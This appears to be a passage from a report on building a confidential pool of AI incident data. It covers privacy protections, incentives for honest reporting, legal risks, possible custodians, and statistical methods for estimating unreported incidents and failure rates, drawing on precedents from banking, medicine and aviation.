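| | Europe | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly deleted data | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Wrong payments | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 11 | 25 | 36 |

If the pool hides only the 2, a reader can recover it by subtracting 14 from 16. If the pool also hides the 14, the reader can recover it from the US column. To protect any one of the four numbers in the middle of the table, the pool has to hide all four or leave out some of the totals.

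The pool also needs a minimum number of contributing firms, because a minimum number of incidents does not protect a firm that filed most of them. If all 50 incidents in a count came from one developer, for example, the count reveals that developer's record. ORX's map applies both minimums.

Leaving small counts blank reduces accuracy mainly for rare failures, which are often the most serious. If a table has ten blanks and each could stand for any number from zero to four, the missing total could be anything from zero to 40. Analysts who treat the blanks as zeros will underestimate the rate. Combining several years of data could make the counts large enough to publish, but the systems may have changed over that time. The data remain almost as easy to audit, because the custodian can still see and check every record.

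### Adding up numbers that nobody can see

Suppression protects members from readers of the published tables, but members still have to trust the custodian. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* notes that a trusted third party could suffer a breach. *Secure multi-party computation* avoids this risk by letting firms calculate a joint result without showing anyone their own data.

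The three developers could add up their incidents as follows, using only the last two digits of every sum:

1. Each developer splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it. A's number is 11, and its shares are 42, 85 and 84. They add up to 211, which ends in 11.
2. Each developer keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each developer adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the last two digits.
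4. Anyone can add up the three announcements to get the total.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 42 | 85 | 84 | 211 | 11 |
| B's number | 17 | 63 | 26 | 106 | 6 |
| C's number | 90 | 38 | 75 | 203 | 3 |
| Sum of shares held | 149 | 186 | 185 | | |
| Announcement | 49 | 86 | 85 | 220 | 20 |

B receives only the number 85 from A. B learns nothing about A's true number from this, because A could have sent 85 whatever that number was. The method gives the right answer as long as the true total is below 100, and a real system would use a much larger limit.

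The result is exact, but the calculation protects only the inputs. A can still subtract its 11 from the total of 20, as it could before.

The main drawback is that the entries are hard to audit. *Reduce to the Max* (2011), which develops a method of this type for data such as network logs and records of security incidents, assumes that every participant enters correct data. If C enters 0 instead of 3, the total is 17 and nobody can tell that it is wrong. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011) applies a similar sum to amounts in billions of dollars and assumes that each lies between 0 and 10,000. Software that enforced such a range would catch a firm that entered dollars instead of billions, but not one that halved its true figure.

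MIT has tried secure computation on real losses with a platform called SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement). SCRAM first analysed 50 cyberattacks on seven large companies, according to TechBeacon's *How MIT's SCRAM could break the cyber-attack logjam*. It calculates on locked data, and each company then uses its own secret key to help unlock only the answer, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments*.

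*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) describes the limits of this prototype. Companies had to enter their data by hand on computers with no network connection, and the system could only produce statistics chosen in advance, by counting and adding. It also relied on a central organisation to combine the keys and the data. One firm formatted its data wrongly, which affected the analysis, and no one could open the file and correct it as they could have in an ordinary database.

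MIT researchers have continued this work. Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, use cryptographic computing to estimate a firm's cyber risk from how its security compares with that of its peers. Magrefty, in *Advancing SCRAM*, describes a version that also hides which firms take part. Hiding participation would be less useful in AI, where the members of a three-developer pool would be easy to guess.

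For an AI pool, the restriction to preset statistics may matter more than the extra computing. Incident categories will change often, and nobody can reclassify an old incident if the pool holds only an encrypted count.

### Adding noise

*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can deduce from the published results, including by subtraction. The pool adds a random number, called noise, to each figure it publishes. The definition compares two databases that are identical except that one of them lacks a particular member's data. For any set of possible results:

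**probability with the member's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it**

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. If ε is 1, including a member's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of about 2.7, so the result is only weak evidence about what that member submitted. A smaller ε gives better protection but requires more noise.

In the most common version, the average size of the noise equals the most the protected data could change the figure, divided by ε. The table shows the average error when ε is 1.

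| What the noise hides | Average error | Relative to a count of 9 | Relative to a count of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incident | 1 | 11% | 0.01% |
| All of one member's incidents, up to 20 | 20 | 222% | 0.2% |

Hiding one incident takes little noise, but it would not help the developers much. If the pool published the total of 20 with an average error of 1, A could still conclude that its rivals had filed about nine. Hiding a member's whole record takes so much noise that a count of 9 could easily be published as anything from −51 to 69. The pool would also have to ignore any incidents beyond the first 20 from each member, which would bias the count downwards.

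Adding noise works much better when counts are large. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, where an error of a few people is negligible next to a state's population. A pool of several thousand deployers could probably use it too.

Publishing more frequently adds more noise to each figure. The values of ε for separate releases add up, so a pool with a total limit of 1 for the year that publishes every quarter can use only 0.25 each time, which makes the noise in each figure four times as large as in a single annual release.

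The noise also makes the results harder to audit. If a journalist knows of 12 incidents and the pool publishes a count of 9, the pool may have missed some, or the noise may have been −3. The pool can at least publish how it generates the noise, so that analysts can include it in their margins of error.

The table compares the three protections.

| Protection | Whom it protects against | Cost in accuracy | Cost in auditability |
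|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Readers of the tables | Rare failures disappear | Low, since the custodian sees everything |
| Secure computation | The custodian and anyone who hacks it | None, if the inputs are correct | High, since nobody can check or reclassify the inputs |
| Differential privacy | Anyone who sees the results | Very high in small pools, low in large ones | Moderate, since the figures no longer match other records exactly |

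### Whether members tell the truth

If nobody can check a firm's reports, the firm may be tempted to hide its worst failures. Kiss and Homolya used game theory to model this problem among banks that pool loss data. Each bank would most like to see everyone else's true losses without revealing its own. If the banks report only once and nobody can detect a false report, every bank does best by misreporting, and the pool is worthless. If they report repeatedly, they may report honestly because they want the pool to survive, but widespread misreporting is still possible.

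Inspections can rule out the bad outcome. Kiss and Homolya found that even the longest possible expulsion may not deter banks from misreporting. In their model, a large enough fine always works, even if inspections are extremely rare. Suppose a developer would save $10 million by hiding an incident and has a 2% chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to deter it. If the chance were 50%, a fine just above $20 million would be enough.

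A voluntary pool could hardly collect $500 million from a member that is free to leave, so it would need frequent inspections. Existing banking pools differ in how much their custodians know. At DIPO, the Italian consortium, the custodian knows which bank reported each event and compares reports with other databases. The Bank of Italy also sometimes requests data, which discourages misreporting. The custodian of the American Bankers Association's consortium does not know who sent each report.

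The model's assumption that one false report makes the whole pool useless is probably too pessimistic, and Kiss and Homolya accept that existing consortia seem to work well. But AI developers may have more to gain from hiding incidents than banks do, because each developer would account for a large part of a small pool. The Italian arrangement therefore seems better suited to AI.

Developers that refuse to show a custodian their usage figures could still contribute them through secure computation. An outside auditor would visit each developer, check the figures against its logs and sign them before they entered the encrypted sum. Neither the custodian nor the other members would see the figures.

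### Antitrust, lawsuits and public records

Competition law is a concern because firms that know each other's current sales or output can more easily avoid competing. Counts of past failures carry little risk of this, but current figures on how much customers use each product are more sensitive.

US antitrust guidelines, in place from 1996 until the agencies withdrew them in 2023, give an idea of what regulators have considered safe. The agencies generally did not challenge health-care providers' surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each figure, and no provider accounted for more than 25% of it. A pool of three AI developers could not meet either of the last two conditions, because it would have too few contributors and at least one of them would account for a third or more of any total.

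Trout and colleagues write that antitrust law does not prevent US insurers from pooling claims data, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts much of the insurance business. They consider competition between insurers a bigger obstacle. The exemption would not cover a pool run by AI developers.

Lawsuits are a more immediate threat to confidentiality. In *discovery*, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other and often from third parties. A promise of confidentiality between a pool and its members generally does not override a court order. ORX therefore lets banks delay reporting the money they set aside for a lawsuit, unless they have disclosed the amount publicly, but they still report their legal fees as they pay them.

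Long delays would be more harmful in AI than in banking. Aldasoro and colleagues found that, even across all types of loss, banks took an average of 251 days to discover an event and another 184 days to recognise the loss in their accounts. A developer might have replaced its model several times before a lawsuit about it ended. An AI pool could ask for the date, type and severity of an incident immediately and let the firm withhold the description until the case is over. The count would then be complete, although a plaintiff could still try to use the record to prove that the firm knew about earlier failures.

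A custodian can also protect members by deleting their names, as NASA does with pilots' reports, so that it has no names to hand over. But without the names, it cannot calculate a rate for each firm or ask a firm about a doubtful record later.

If a government agency holds the data, outsiders may request it under freedom-of-information laws. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies that share warnings about cyber threats from some of these requests and from some antitrust claims. But Congress has repeatedly let the Act lapse, as Trout and colleagues note. Even when in force, it would not obviously cover a report that an AI agent paid the wrong refund, because no cyber threat is involved. Congress would probably have to write a separate exemption for AI incidents.

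### Who could run the pool

| Organisation | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Already hold detailed logs and usage data | Would control the evidence about their own failures |
| Insurers | See claims from many deployers and can demand information | See little of what never leads to a claim |
| Government | Can make reporting compulsory | Firms may fear penalties and public-records requests |
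| Independent body | Neither competes with members nor punishes them | Needs funding, and members can refuse to join |

Developers could start fastest by adding common definitions, incident counts and exposure data to the Frontier Model Forum's existing information-sharing agreement. But the Forum's members would then decide what to publish about themselves, so insurers and regulators would have good reason to doubt a low failure rate from the Forum.

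Trout and colleagues want insurers and reinsurers, which insure other insurers, to build a shared database modeled on CyberAcuView, a company through which insurers pool data on cyber claims. The database would combine public reports with policyholders' private data. Insurers learn about cases settled out of court, which the public record often misses, and they could require a detailed technical report before paying a large claim. Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers work with model providers to measure exposure by tracking how much AI each policyholder uses.

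Insurers have often refused to share data that might help them set better prices than their competitors. Trout and colleagues expect this advantage to fade in AI, because the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months and old data soon lose their value. But pooled data would go out of date just as quickly, which weakens the case for a shared database. Trout works for a company that specialises in insuring AI, and several co-authors work for other insurers, so they have a commercial interest in the plan.

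An insurers' database would also leave out most near misses. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers would share near misses that might hurt their reputation under any voluntary scheme. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information. They therefore want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. In addition, they propose a voluntary, anonymous database at a non-regulatory agency such as NIST that would accept reports from employees as well as companies.

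Another US plan, a centre for sharing information about AI threats to critical infrastructure, appears to have stalled. Trout and colleagues infer this from freedom-of-information requests from early 2026. Even if the government revived it, the centre would do little for the vast majority of companies that use agents.

An independent body modelled on ORX would probably be the best custodian, provided that it could inspect members' records. Three AI developers could easily afford to fund it. ORX charges £47,250 a year plus a joining fee of £59,500, according to its *From insight to impact* (2026). At that annual price, 79 banks would pay about £3.7 million in total, which three developers could match by paying about £1.2 million each. But the custodian would then depend on each developer for a third of its budget, which would make it hard to expel one. Fees from insurers and deployers would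 make it more independent.

Banks could test the idea without creating a new organisation. ORX already runs a separate service for cyber events, and its *Cyber Operational Risk Reporting Standards* include their own requirements for reporting exposure. A similar service for AI could collect incidents and the number of tasks that agents perform at each bank. It would need a different threshold from the main database's €20,000, because an agent that wrongly closes a customer's account may do serious harm while costing the bank less than that.

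## Estimating how many incidents go unreported

Analysts can correct for missing incidents by dividing the number of reports by the probability that an incident is reported. That probability is hard to estimate because nobody keeps a list of unreported incidents. Researchers in medicine, aviation and banking have tried several methods, with mixed results.

### Drug reactions and hospital injuries

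Patients and health workers in the US can report a suspected drug reaction to the manufacturer or to the FDA, which regulates medicines and food. CU Anschutz's university data guide, *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)*, explains that these reports are voluntary, but a manufacturer that receives one must forward it to the agency. The FDA has stored the reports in the FAERS database, with each reaction coded in standard medical terms. The agency launched a successor, AEMS, on 11 March 2026, which covers all the products it regulates, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). The FDA says the seven older databases together handled about 6 million reports a year.

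The reports are mainly meant to reveal clusters of reactions that might point to an unknown risk. The FDA says the reports, though numerous, cannot be used to estimate how often a reaction occurs. The agency does not verify them or require proof that the drug caused the reaction. CU Anschutz adds that many reactions are never reported to the FDA, and that some appear twice because a patient and a manufacturer both reported them. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without any trouble.

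Reporting also changes for reasons unrelated to safety. Media attention, class-action lawsuits and how long a drug has been on the market all influence it, according to an FDA presentation. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* quotes the AEMS website's disclaimer, which therefore warns against using the data alone to compare products or periods.

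To find out how many adverse drug reactions go unreported, researchers need a more thorough count to compare with the reports. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that made such a comparison, mostly by monitoring patients in hospitals or general practices. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For the same number of reports, the estimated total is nine times as high at 98% as at 82%.

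| Share unreported | Reporting probability | Reactions implied by 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 18% | 556 |
| 94% | 6% | 1,667 |
| 98% | 2% | 5,000 |

The highest total is nine times the lowest. Applying the median of 94% from medicine to an AI pool would produce a precise-looking number with very little evidence to support it.

Severe reactions can go unreported too. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4% had been reported to the national monitoring programme. At a single Australian centre, by contrast, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report. Because the reporting rate for severe skin reactions was about 18 times higher in one study than in the other, analysts should estimate the reporting probability separately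 for each reporting system.

Hospitals have the same problem with their internal incident reports. Classen, Resar and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2011) applied three methods to the same 795 patient records from three large US hospitals.

| Method | Adverse events found |
|---|---|
| Voluntary reports by hospital staff | 4 |
| Automated search of discharge codes | 35 |
| Review of patients' charts | 354 |

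For the chart review, trained staff looked for warning signs, such as a dose of an antidote, and then checked whether treatment had harmed the patient. A doctor confirmed their findings. The review found 354 events, almost 90 times as many as the hospitals' own reporting systems. Part of the gap is probably because reviewers also counted temporary harm that a busy nurse might not consider an incident. But a chart contains only what somebody wrote down, so even the review's count may be too low.

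The thorough count can cover different patients if both counts are measured against exposure. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared reactions per 10,000 daily doses in spontaneous reports and in a study that followed patients actively. Suppose the active study finds 50 reactions per 10,000 doses and the spontaneous reports contain two per 10,000. The probability that a reaction is reported is then about 4%.

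An AI pool could monitor a few deployers closely and compare their incidents per task with the rate that other members report. This would work only if the monitored deployers used similar agents for similar work. Deployers that volunteer for monitoring may also be unusually careful, and their low incident rate would then make the other members' reporting look more complete than it is.

### NASA's survey of pilots

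NASA tried to avoid the problem of missing reports by asking pilots directly. Its voluntary reporting system could not show how often events happened, so in the late 1990s the agency began developing a telephone survey called the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). A contractor, Battelle, first compared telephone, postal and face-to-face interviews in a trial with 630 airline pilots. It concluded that 8,000 to 9,000 telephone interviews a year would give sound statistics, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on the Review of the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2008).

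Between April 2001 and December 2004, Battelle interviewed about 25,000 airline pilots and 5,000 general aviation pilots, who fly mostly private and corporate aircraft. Interviewers asked how many times each pilot had experienced various events during a recent period, such as 60 days. To measure exposure, they also asked how many hours and flight legs (a leg is one take-off and landing) the pilot had flown.

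Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen pilots in a phone survey recall a total of 30 bird strikes over 60,000 flight legs. The rate is one per 2,000 legs, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how many of the pilots would have filed a report. Pilots who never file reports are as likely to be called as those who file often. The survey replaces the unknown reporting probability with a known chance of selection, provided that pilots answer the phone and remember correctly.

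The survey became famous because NASA withheld the results. In October 2007, the Associated Press revealed that the agency had refused a freedom-of-information request for the data. One of NASA's reasons was that publication could damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. After a congressional hearing, NASA released an edited version of the data on 31 December 2007. It had spent $11.23 million on the project, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General, and had never published an analysis of the data.

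Two official reviews then assessed different aspects of the survey. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, mainly judged whether such a survey could work, and called it "a successful proof of concept". According to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), the planning followed accepted principles, but parts of the sampling and data entry needed revision. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, judged whether this survey's answers were good enough, and recommended that nobody use the public data to calculate event rates or trends.

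They were not, because a few pilots gave answers that outweighed everyone else's. The table's figures come from the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the Utility of NAOMS Data*.

| Event | Total reported | Reported by a few pilots | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went off the edge of a runway | 350 | 338 by 11 pilots | 97% |
| Tail struck the runway on landing | 80 | 59 by 4 pilots | 74% |
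| Landed without clearance | 541 | 363 by 4 pilots | 67% |
| Shut down an engine as a precaution | 365 | 129 by 6 pilots | 35% |

If analysts discard the 11 pilots' answers, the number of runway-edge events falls from 350 to 12 and the estimated rate falls by about 97%. The estimate therefore depends far more on which pilots analysts believe than on the sample size. The Council also made a mistake in its figures. It says that 33 pilots reported at least one such event, so the other 22 must have reported at least 22 events, not 12.

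Some answers were impossible. One pilot was recorded as landing without clearance 303 times in a period with fewer than 14 flight legs, so either the pilot misspoke or someone typed the number wrongly. The interviewers' software could have caught the error by comparing the number of events with the number of legs, but evidently nobody had set it up to do so. An AI pool should run a similar check and query any member that reports more wrong payments than total payments.

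The survey also had subtler biases. Large aircraft were over-represented in the sample, and a flight with three pilots was more likely to be included than a flight with two. Some pilots also reported flying they had done outside the airlines. Analysts can often correct for unequal chances of selection by giving less weight to over-represented flights, but NASA's team had not recorded enough information to do this.

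The Council accepted that some of these problems matter less for trends. If pilots forget 30% of bird strikes every year, reported strikes will still halve when actual strikes do. But this works only if the bias stays constant, and the attacks of 11 September 2001, five months after the interviews began, may have changed what pilots considered a safety event. NASA had also edited the data to protect pilots' identities, replacing interview dates with years and grouping flight hours and legs into broad bands, which made trends harder to study.

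A survey could work better for AI than it did for NASA. A pool could select deployers at random and ask their staff to report incidents and tasks from company records, so that they would largely not have to rely on memory. The survey would still miss failures that nobody noticed. Members of the pool would also need to agree in writing on publication before the first interview, so that they could not block embarrassing results later.

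### Estimating the total from two lists

*Capture-recapture* estimates a total without a thorough count or a random sample. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a new catch has marks. For incidents, the two catches are two lists that different people compiled independently.

Suppose insurers have a list of 60 AI incidents from claims, and a consumer agency has a list of 40 from complaints. Twelve incidents are on both. The claims list therefore contains 12 of the agency's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it contains 30% of all incidents too, the total must be 60 / 0.30 = 200. In general:

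**estimated total = incidents on list A × incidents on list B / incidents on both**

| | On the complaints list | Not on the complaints list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the claims list | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Not on the claims list | 28 | **112** | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The two lists together contain 88 different incidents, so an estimated 112 are on neither. If both organisations submit their lists to a pool, the pool will contain 88 of an estimated 200 incidents, a reporting probability of 44%.

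Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. If the true total is 200 and the lists are independent, the overlap will usually be between 7 and 17 incidents. An overlap of 7 would give an estimate of 343, and an overlap of 17 would give 141. Longer lists narrow the range of estimates.

A bigger problem is that some incidents are more notable than others. A failure that costs a customer $100,000 is likely to lead to both a claim and a complaint, while a wrong refund of $20 probably leads to neither. The next table divides the same 200 incidents into 40 notable ones and 160 ordinary ones. The claims list includes 90% of the notable incidents and 15% of the ordinary ones. The complaints list includes 70% of the notable incidents and 7.5% of the ordinary ones.

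| | Incidents | On the claims list | On the complaints list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 40 | 36 | 28 | 25 |
| Ordinary | 160 | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 40 | 27 |

The lists are as long as before, but they now share 27 incidents because both contain most of the notable ones. The formula gives 60 × 40 / 27, or about 89 incidents. Since the lists contain 73 different incidents, an analyst would conclude that only 16 are missing, when 127 actually are.

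Analysts can reduce this error by estimating each group separately. The notable incidents give 36 × 28 / 25, or about 40, and the ordinary ones give 24 × 12 / 2 = 144. The total of 184 is much closer to 200. But the estimate for ordinary incidents depends on just two matches, and with one match it would have been 288. The method also works only if analysts can see what makes an incident notable.

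The estimate can also be too high. If the insurers cover mostly businesses and the agency hears mostly from consumers, few incidents can appear on both lists. An overlap of four instead of 12 would raise the estimate from 200 to 600. Poor matching also raises the estimate. Analysts who miss 3 of the 12 shared incidents would estimate 267. This is a danger for a confidential pool, because a custodian that deletes names, places and product versions may no longer be able to tell that two records describe the same event.

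Using the overlap between public AI incident databases to estimate how many incidents are missing would probably give a number that is much too low, because the databases depend on media coverage. An incident that makes headlines is likely to enter several of them, so the overlap could be large even if many incidents entered none because no journalist heard about them. The estimate might still be useful as a rough minimum, provided that the databases covered the same kinds of incident and analysts matched the records correctly.

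Better lists would come from people who learn about failures in different ways, such as a developer's monitoring team and its customers' support staff. Even then, the method covers only incidents that could have reached at least one list. It will miss a wrong figure that an agent enters in a spreadsheet if nobody notices the error.

### When large losses are more likely to become public

Banks have studied how the severity of an event affects the chance that it becomes public. *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk* (de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues, 2003) analysed two commercial databases of operational losses above $1 million. The vendors had collected these losses from news stories, court documents and company filings, much as the AI databases collect incidents. Large losses attract more attention, so they make up a larger share of such a database than of all losses.

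The table shows the effect for 1,000 invented losses of three sizes, using the reporting probabilities that de Fontnouvelle and colleagues estimated.

| Size of loss | Losses | Chance of becoming public | Public losses | Share of all losses | Share of public losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 900 | 10% | 90 | 90% | 63% |
| $86 million | 90 | 50% | 45 | 9% | 31% |
| $500 million | 10 | 80% | 8 | 1% | 6% |

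The average public loss is $58 million, while the average of all the losses is $17 million. If the probabilities that losses become public were known, dividing the numbers of public losses by them would give the true numbers. In practice, these probabilities are unknown, and de Fontnouvelle and colleagues had to estimate them from the same database that supplied the losses.

They used a *random-truncation* model, in which every loss has its own hidden cut-off and becomes public only if it is larger than that cut-off. The cut-off varies because publicity depends on many accidents, such as whether a customer sues or a reporter is interested. The sizes of the public losses then have this distribution:

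**density of observed losses at x = f(x)G(x) / ∫ f(x)G(x) dx**

- *x* is the size of a loss, measured as the natural logarithm of its amount in millions of dollars. A loss of $1 million has an x of 0.
- *f(x)* is the density of all losses above $1 million, including those that never became public. It describes how common each size really is.
- *G(x)* is the probability that the hidden cut-off is below x, which is also the probability that a loss of size x becomes public.
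- *∫ f(x)G(x) dx* adds up f(x)G(x) over all sizes. It equals the overall share of losses that become public, and dividing by it makes the density of observed losses add up to 1.

The database reveals only the combination of f and G. An abundance of huge losses could mean that huge losses are common, or that small ones stay secret. To separate the two explanations, de Fontnouvelle and colleagues assumed a particular shape for each curve:

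**f(x) = e^(−x/b) / b**

**G(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − τ)))**

A larger *b* means very large losses are more common. *τ* is the size at which a loss has a 50% chance of becoming public, and *β* controls how quickly that chance rises with size. The researchers then found the values of *b*, *β* and *τ* that made the observed losses most likely. Both databases gave a *b* of about 0.65, a *β* of about 0.8 and a *τ* equivalent to $86 million.

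The correction cut the estimated 99th percentile of losses from more than $300 million to just over $20 million. A bank that used the raw data would therefore greatly overestimate how severe its losses were likely to be. The fitted values also imply, by integration, that only about 5% of losses above $1 million became public.

That 5% depends heavily on the assumed shapes, because the database contains few small losses and the model has to infer how many are missing. Some evidence suggests the shapes are reasonable. The model fitted most of the data well, and raising the threshold from $1 million to as much as $10 million did not significantly change b. But the model fitted the largest losses less well. In one database, it predicted a maximum loss of $1.8 billion, and the actual maximum was about $3 billion.

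The researchers also could not fully separate f from G. They found that public losses differed in size between business lines such as trading and retail banking, but could not determine from their statistical tests whether the losses themselves differed or journalists and courts exposed them differently. Analysts using an AI incident pool would have the same difficulty telling whether medical agents cause worse harm than shopping agents or whether their harm merely gets more attention.

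Correcting for missing reports can raise the estimated risk as well as lower it. Guillen, Gustafsson and colleagues (2007), in *Using External Data in Operational Risk*, asked eight senior risk managers at an insurance company how likely losses of various sizes were to become public. They used the answers to correct a database of more than 10,000 losses. The correction raised the number of internal frauds from 1,247 to between 1,708 and 1,798, depending on the model. The estimated total loss in a one-in-a-thousand year rose by 27% to 114%.

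In the invented example, the public losses have too high an average but total only $8.3 billion, compared with $17.2 billion for all 1,000 losses. Correcting for unreported losses therefore lowers the average and raises the total. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues corrected only the sizes of losses. For the number, they used banks' own estimate that a large international bank has 50 to 80 losses above $1 million a year. Guillen and colleagues corrected both the sizes and the number, although they concede that very little is known about whether such expert estimates are valid.

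For AI, the model would best suit insurance claims, because they include an amount of money. Most incident records have only a severity grade or a description, and a few grades provide too little information to separate f from G. The press also covers well-known developers more closely, so a model based on severity alone would give misleading results.

### AI incidents in companies' securities filings

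Two studies from 2026 appear to measure the reporting probability for AI directly. Companies listed in the US must regularly tell investors about important risks and events in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether incidents in the AI Incident Database appeared in these filings. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 to 21 listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following 12 months.

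| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

*Whose Risks Count?* found a similar result in a larger collection of 1,901 incidents from three public databases. The companies themselves had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be, because both studies drew on the AI Incident Database and the same few technology companies dominate both samples.

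A base-rate calculation requires the probability that an incident appears in the pool given that it happened. The 1.3% and 1.7% figures measure the probability that an incident appears in a filing given that a public database contains it. Neither figure can be used as the reporting probability or converted into it, because both studies omit incidents that never became public.

Filings also have a different purpose from incident reports. A company has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's harmful answer to one user rarely affects the value of a company like Alphabet. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that a missing disclosure does not show that a company broke the law. A company that leaves an incident out of its filings might readily submit it to a confidential pool with a lower reporting threshold.

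*Whose Risks Count?* reports that for 50% of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. A general warning that AI may produce errors counted as disclosure, so companies did not necessarily report the other half of the incidents. The share of incidents with no such disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies had started to mention more kinds of AI risk, but they still seldom mentioned actual incidents.

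The studies offer some evidence about which incidents companies disclose. The seven disclosed incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla found mostly involved large financial effects or legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges from closing its algorithm-driven home-buying business, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring of its self-driving subsidiary Cruise. None of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made errors led to a specific disclosure. This fits the idea of a hidden cut-off based on financial cost.

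Harm to people was a weaker predictor of disclosure. Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents (4.8%) and 4 of the 215 limited ones (1.9%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if companies had disclosed at least about 13% of the severe incidents.

Chincholikar and Chawla also checked for disclosures that their search had missed. They read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the 300 incidents without a specific disclosure, and found none that the search had missed. A sample that small could rule out only a miss rate above about 7%. A 7% miss rate across the 300 would mean 21 more disclosures, three times as many as the seven they found. A pool that audits its members for unreported incidents would likewise need to check hundreds of cases to show that few were missing.

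Researchers could learn more from the filings by also searching in the opposite direction, collecting every AI incident that companies mention in them and counting how many are in the database. Suppose they found 14, including the seven that Chincholikar and Chawla matched. The database would contain half of the incidents in the filings, and the capture-recapture formula would give a total of 307 × 14 / 7 = 614. If they found 70, the database would contain a tenth, and the estimate would be 3,070. Both figures would probably be too low, because expensive failures and lawsuits tend to reach both investors and the press.

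## Measuring rates from sampled logs

A pool doesn't have to wait for anyone to report an incident. Developers already keep logs of what users asked and what their systems did, so each firm could search a random sample of its logs for a particular kind of failure. The procedure would have five steps:

1. The pool defines the failure and the unit, such as a conversation in which a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine.
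2. Each firm draws a random sample from all its conversations in the period.
3. The firm runs a classifier over the sample. This is a program, often a language model itself, that flags conversations that may contain the failure. Every firm uses the same one.
4. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversations and confirm or reject each one.
5. The firm submits the numbers of conversations it sampled, flagged and confirmed, along with the classifier's *sensitivity*, the share of real failures that it flags.

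The sample supplies both the numerator and the denominator of the failure rate, because every confirmed failure comes from a sampled conversation. If a firm confirms 12 failures in 2 million sampled conversations, it has found six per million. The count depends on the classifier's sensitivity, which the pool can test, rather than on whether someone at the firm notices a failure and chooses to report it.

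The sample size also doesn't show how much people use a product, because a firm with 10 million conversations and one with 10 billion can both submit a sample of 2 million. Firms that want to hide their rates from each other could still add up their counts through secure computation.

Firms can search risky logs more thoroughly than others. Suppose 100,000 of a firm's 10 million agent tasks involve a payment. The firm checks all of these and a random 1% of the rest, and finds 30 failures among the payments and two elsewhere. Each of those two counts as 100 failures, so the estimated total is 230, or 23 per million tasks. But 200 of the 230 are extrapolated from two cases, so the overall rate is much less certain than the rate for payments.

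### How airlines pool flight data

Airlines have used a similar method for decades. Under a flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) programme, recorders on the aircraft store measurements such as speed and altitude throughout each flight. Software then searches the data for events such as a landing approach that is too fast or too steep. The pilot doesn't have to notice the event or admit to it. The recorders also capture the uneventful flights, so an airline that finds 40 such approaches in 10,000 flights can calculate a rate of four per 1,000.

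According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 20 US airlines routinely analysed FOQA data around 2008, but until that year none had a robust way to compare its results with the rest of the industry. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), a collaboration between the FAA and the industry, made that comparison possible. For example, an airline with four fast or steep approaches per 1,000 flights could learn that the industry average was three, without seeing any rival's figure.

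To protect airlines, ASIAS has analysts query anonymous, combined data held on separate servers, and the FAA gave the job of combining the data to a research centre at the non-profit MITRE Corporation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NASA helped develop a system that links flights to airport weather without showing analysts the flight number, airline or pilot. The FAA has also said that it will use the information only for safety, not for punishment, according to *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)*.

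These protections seem to have been enough to attract members. The business aviation association NBAA (2019) reported that 47 airlines and 88 business aircraft operators were taking part by 2019. The Flight Safety Foundation says the airlines have contributed FOQA data from "many millions" of flights.

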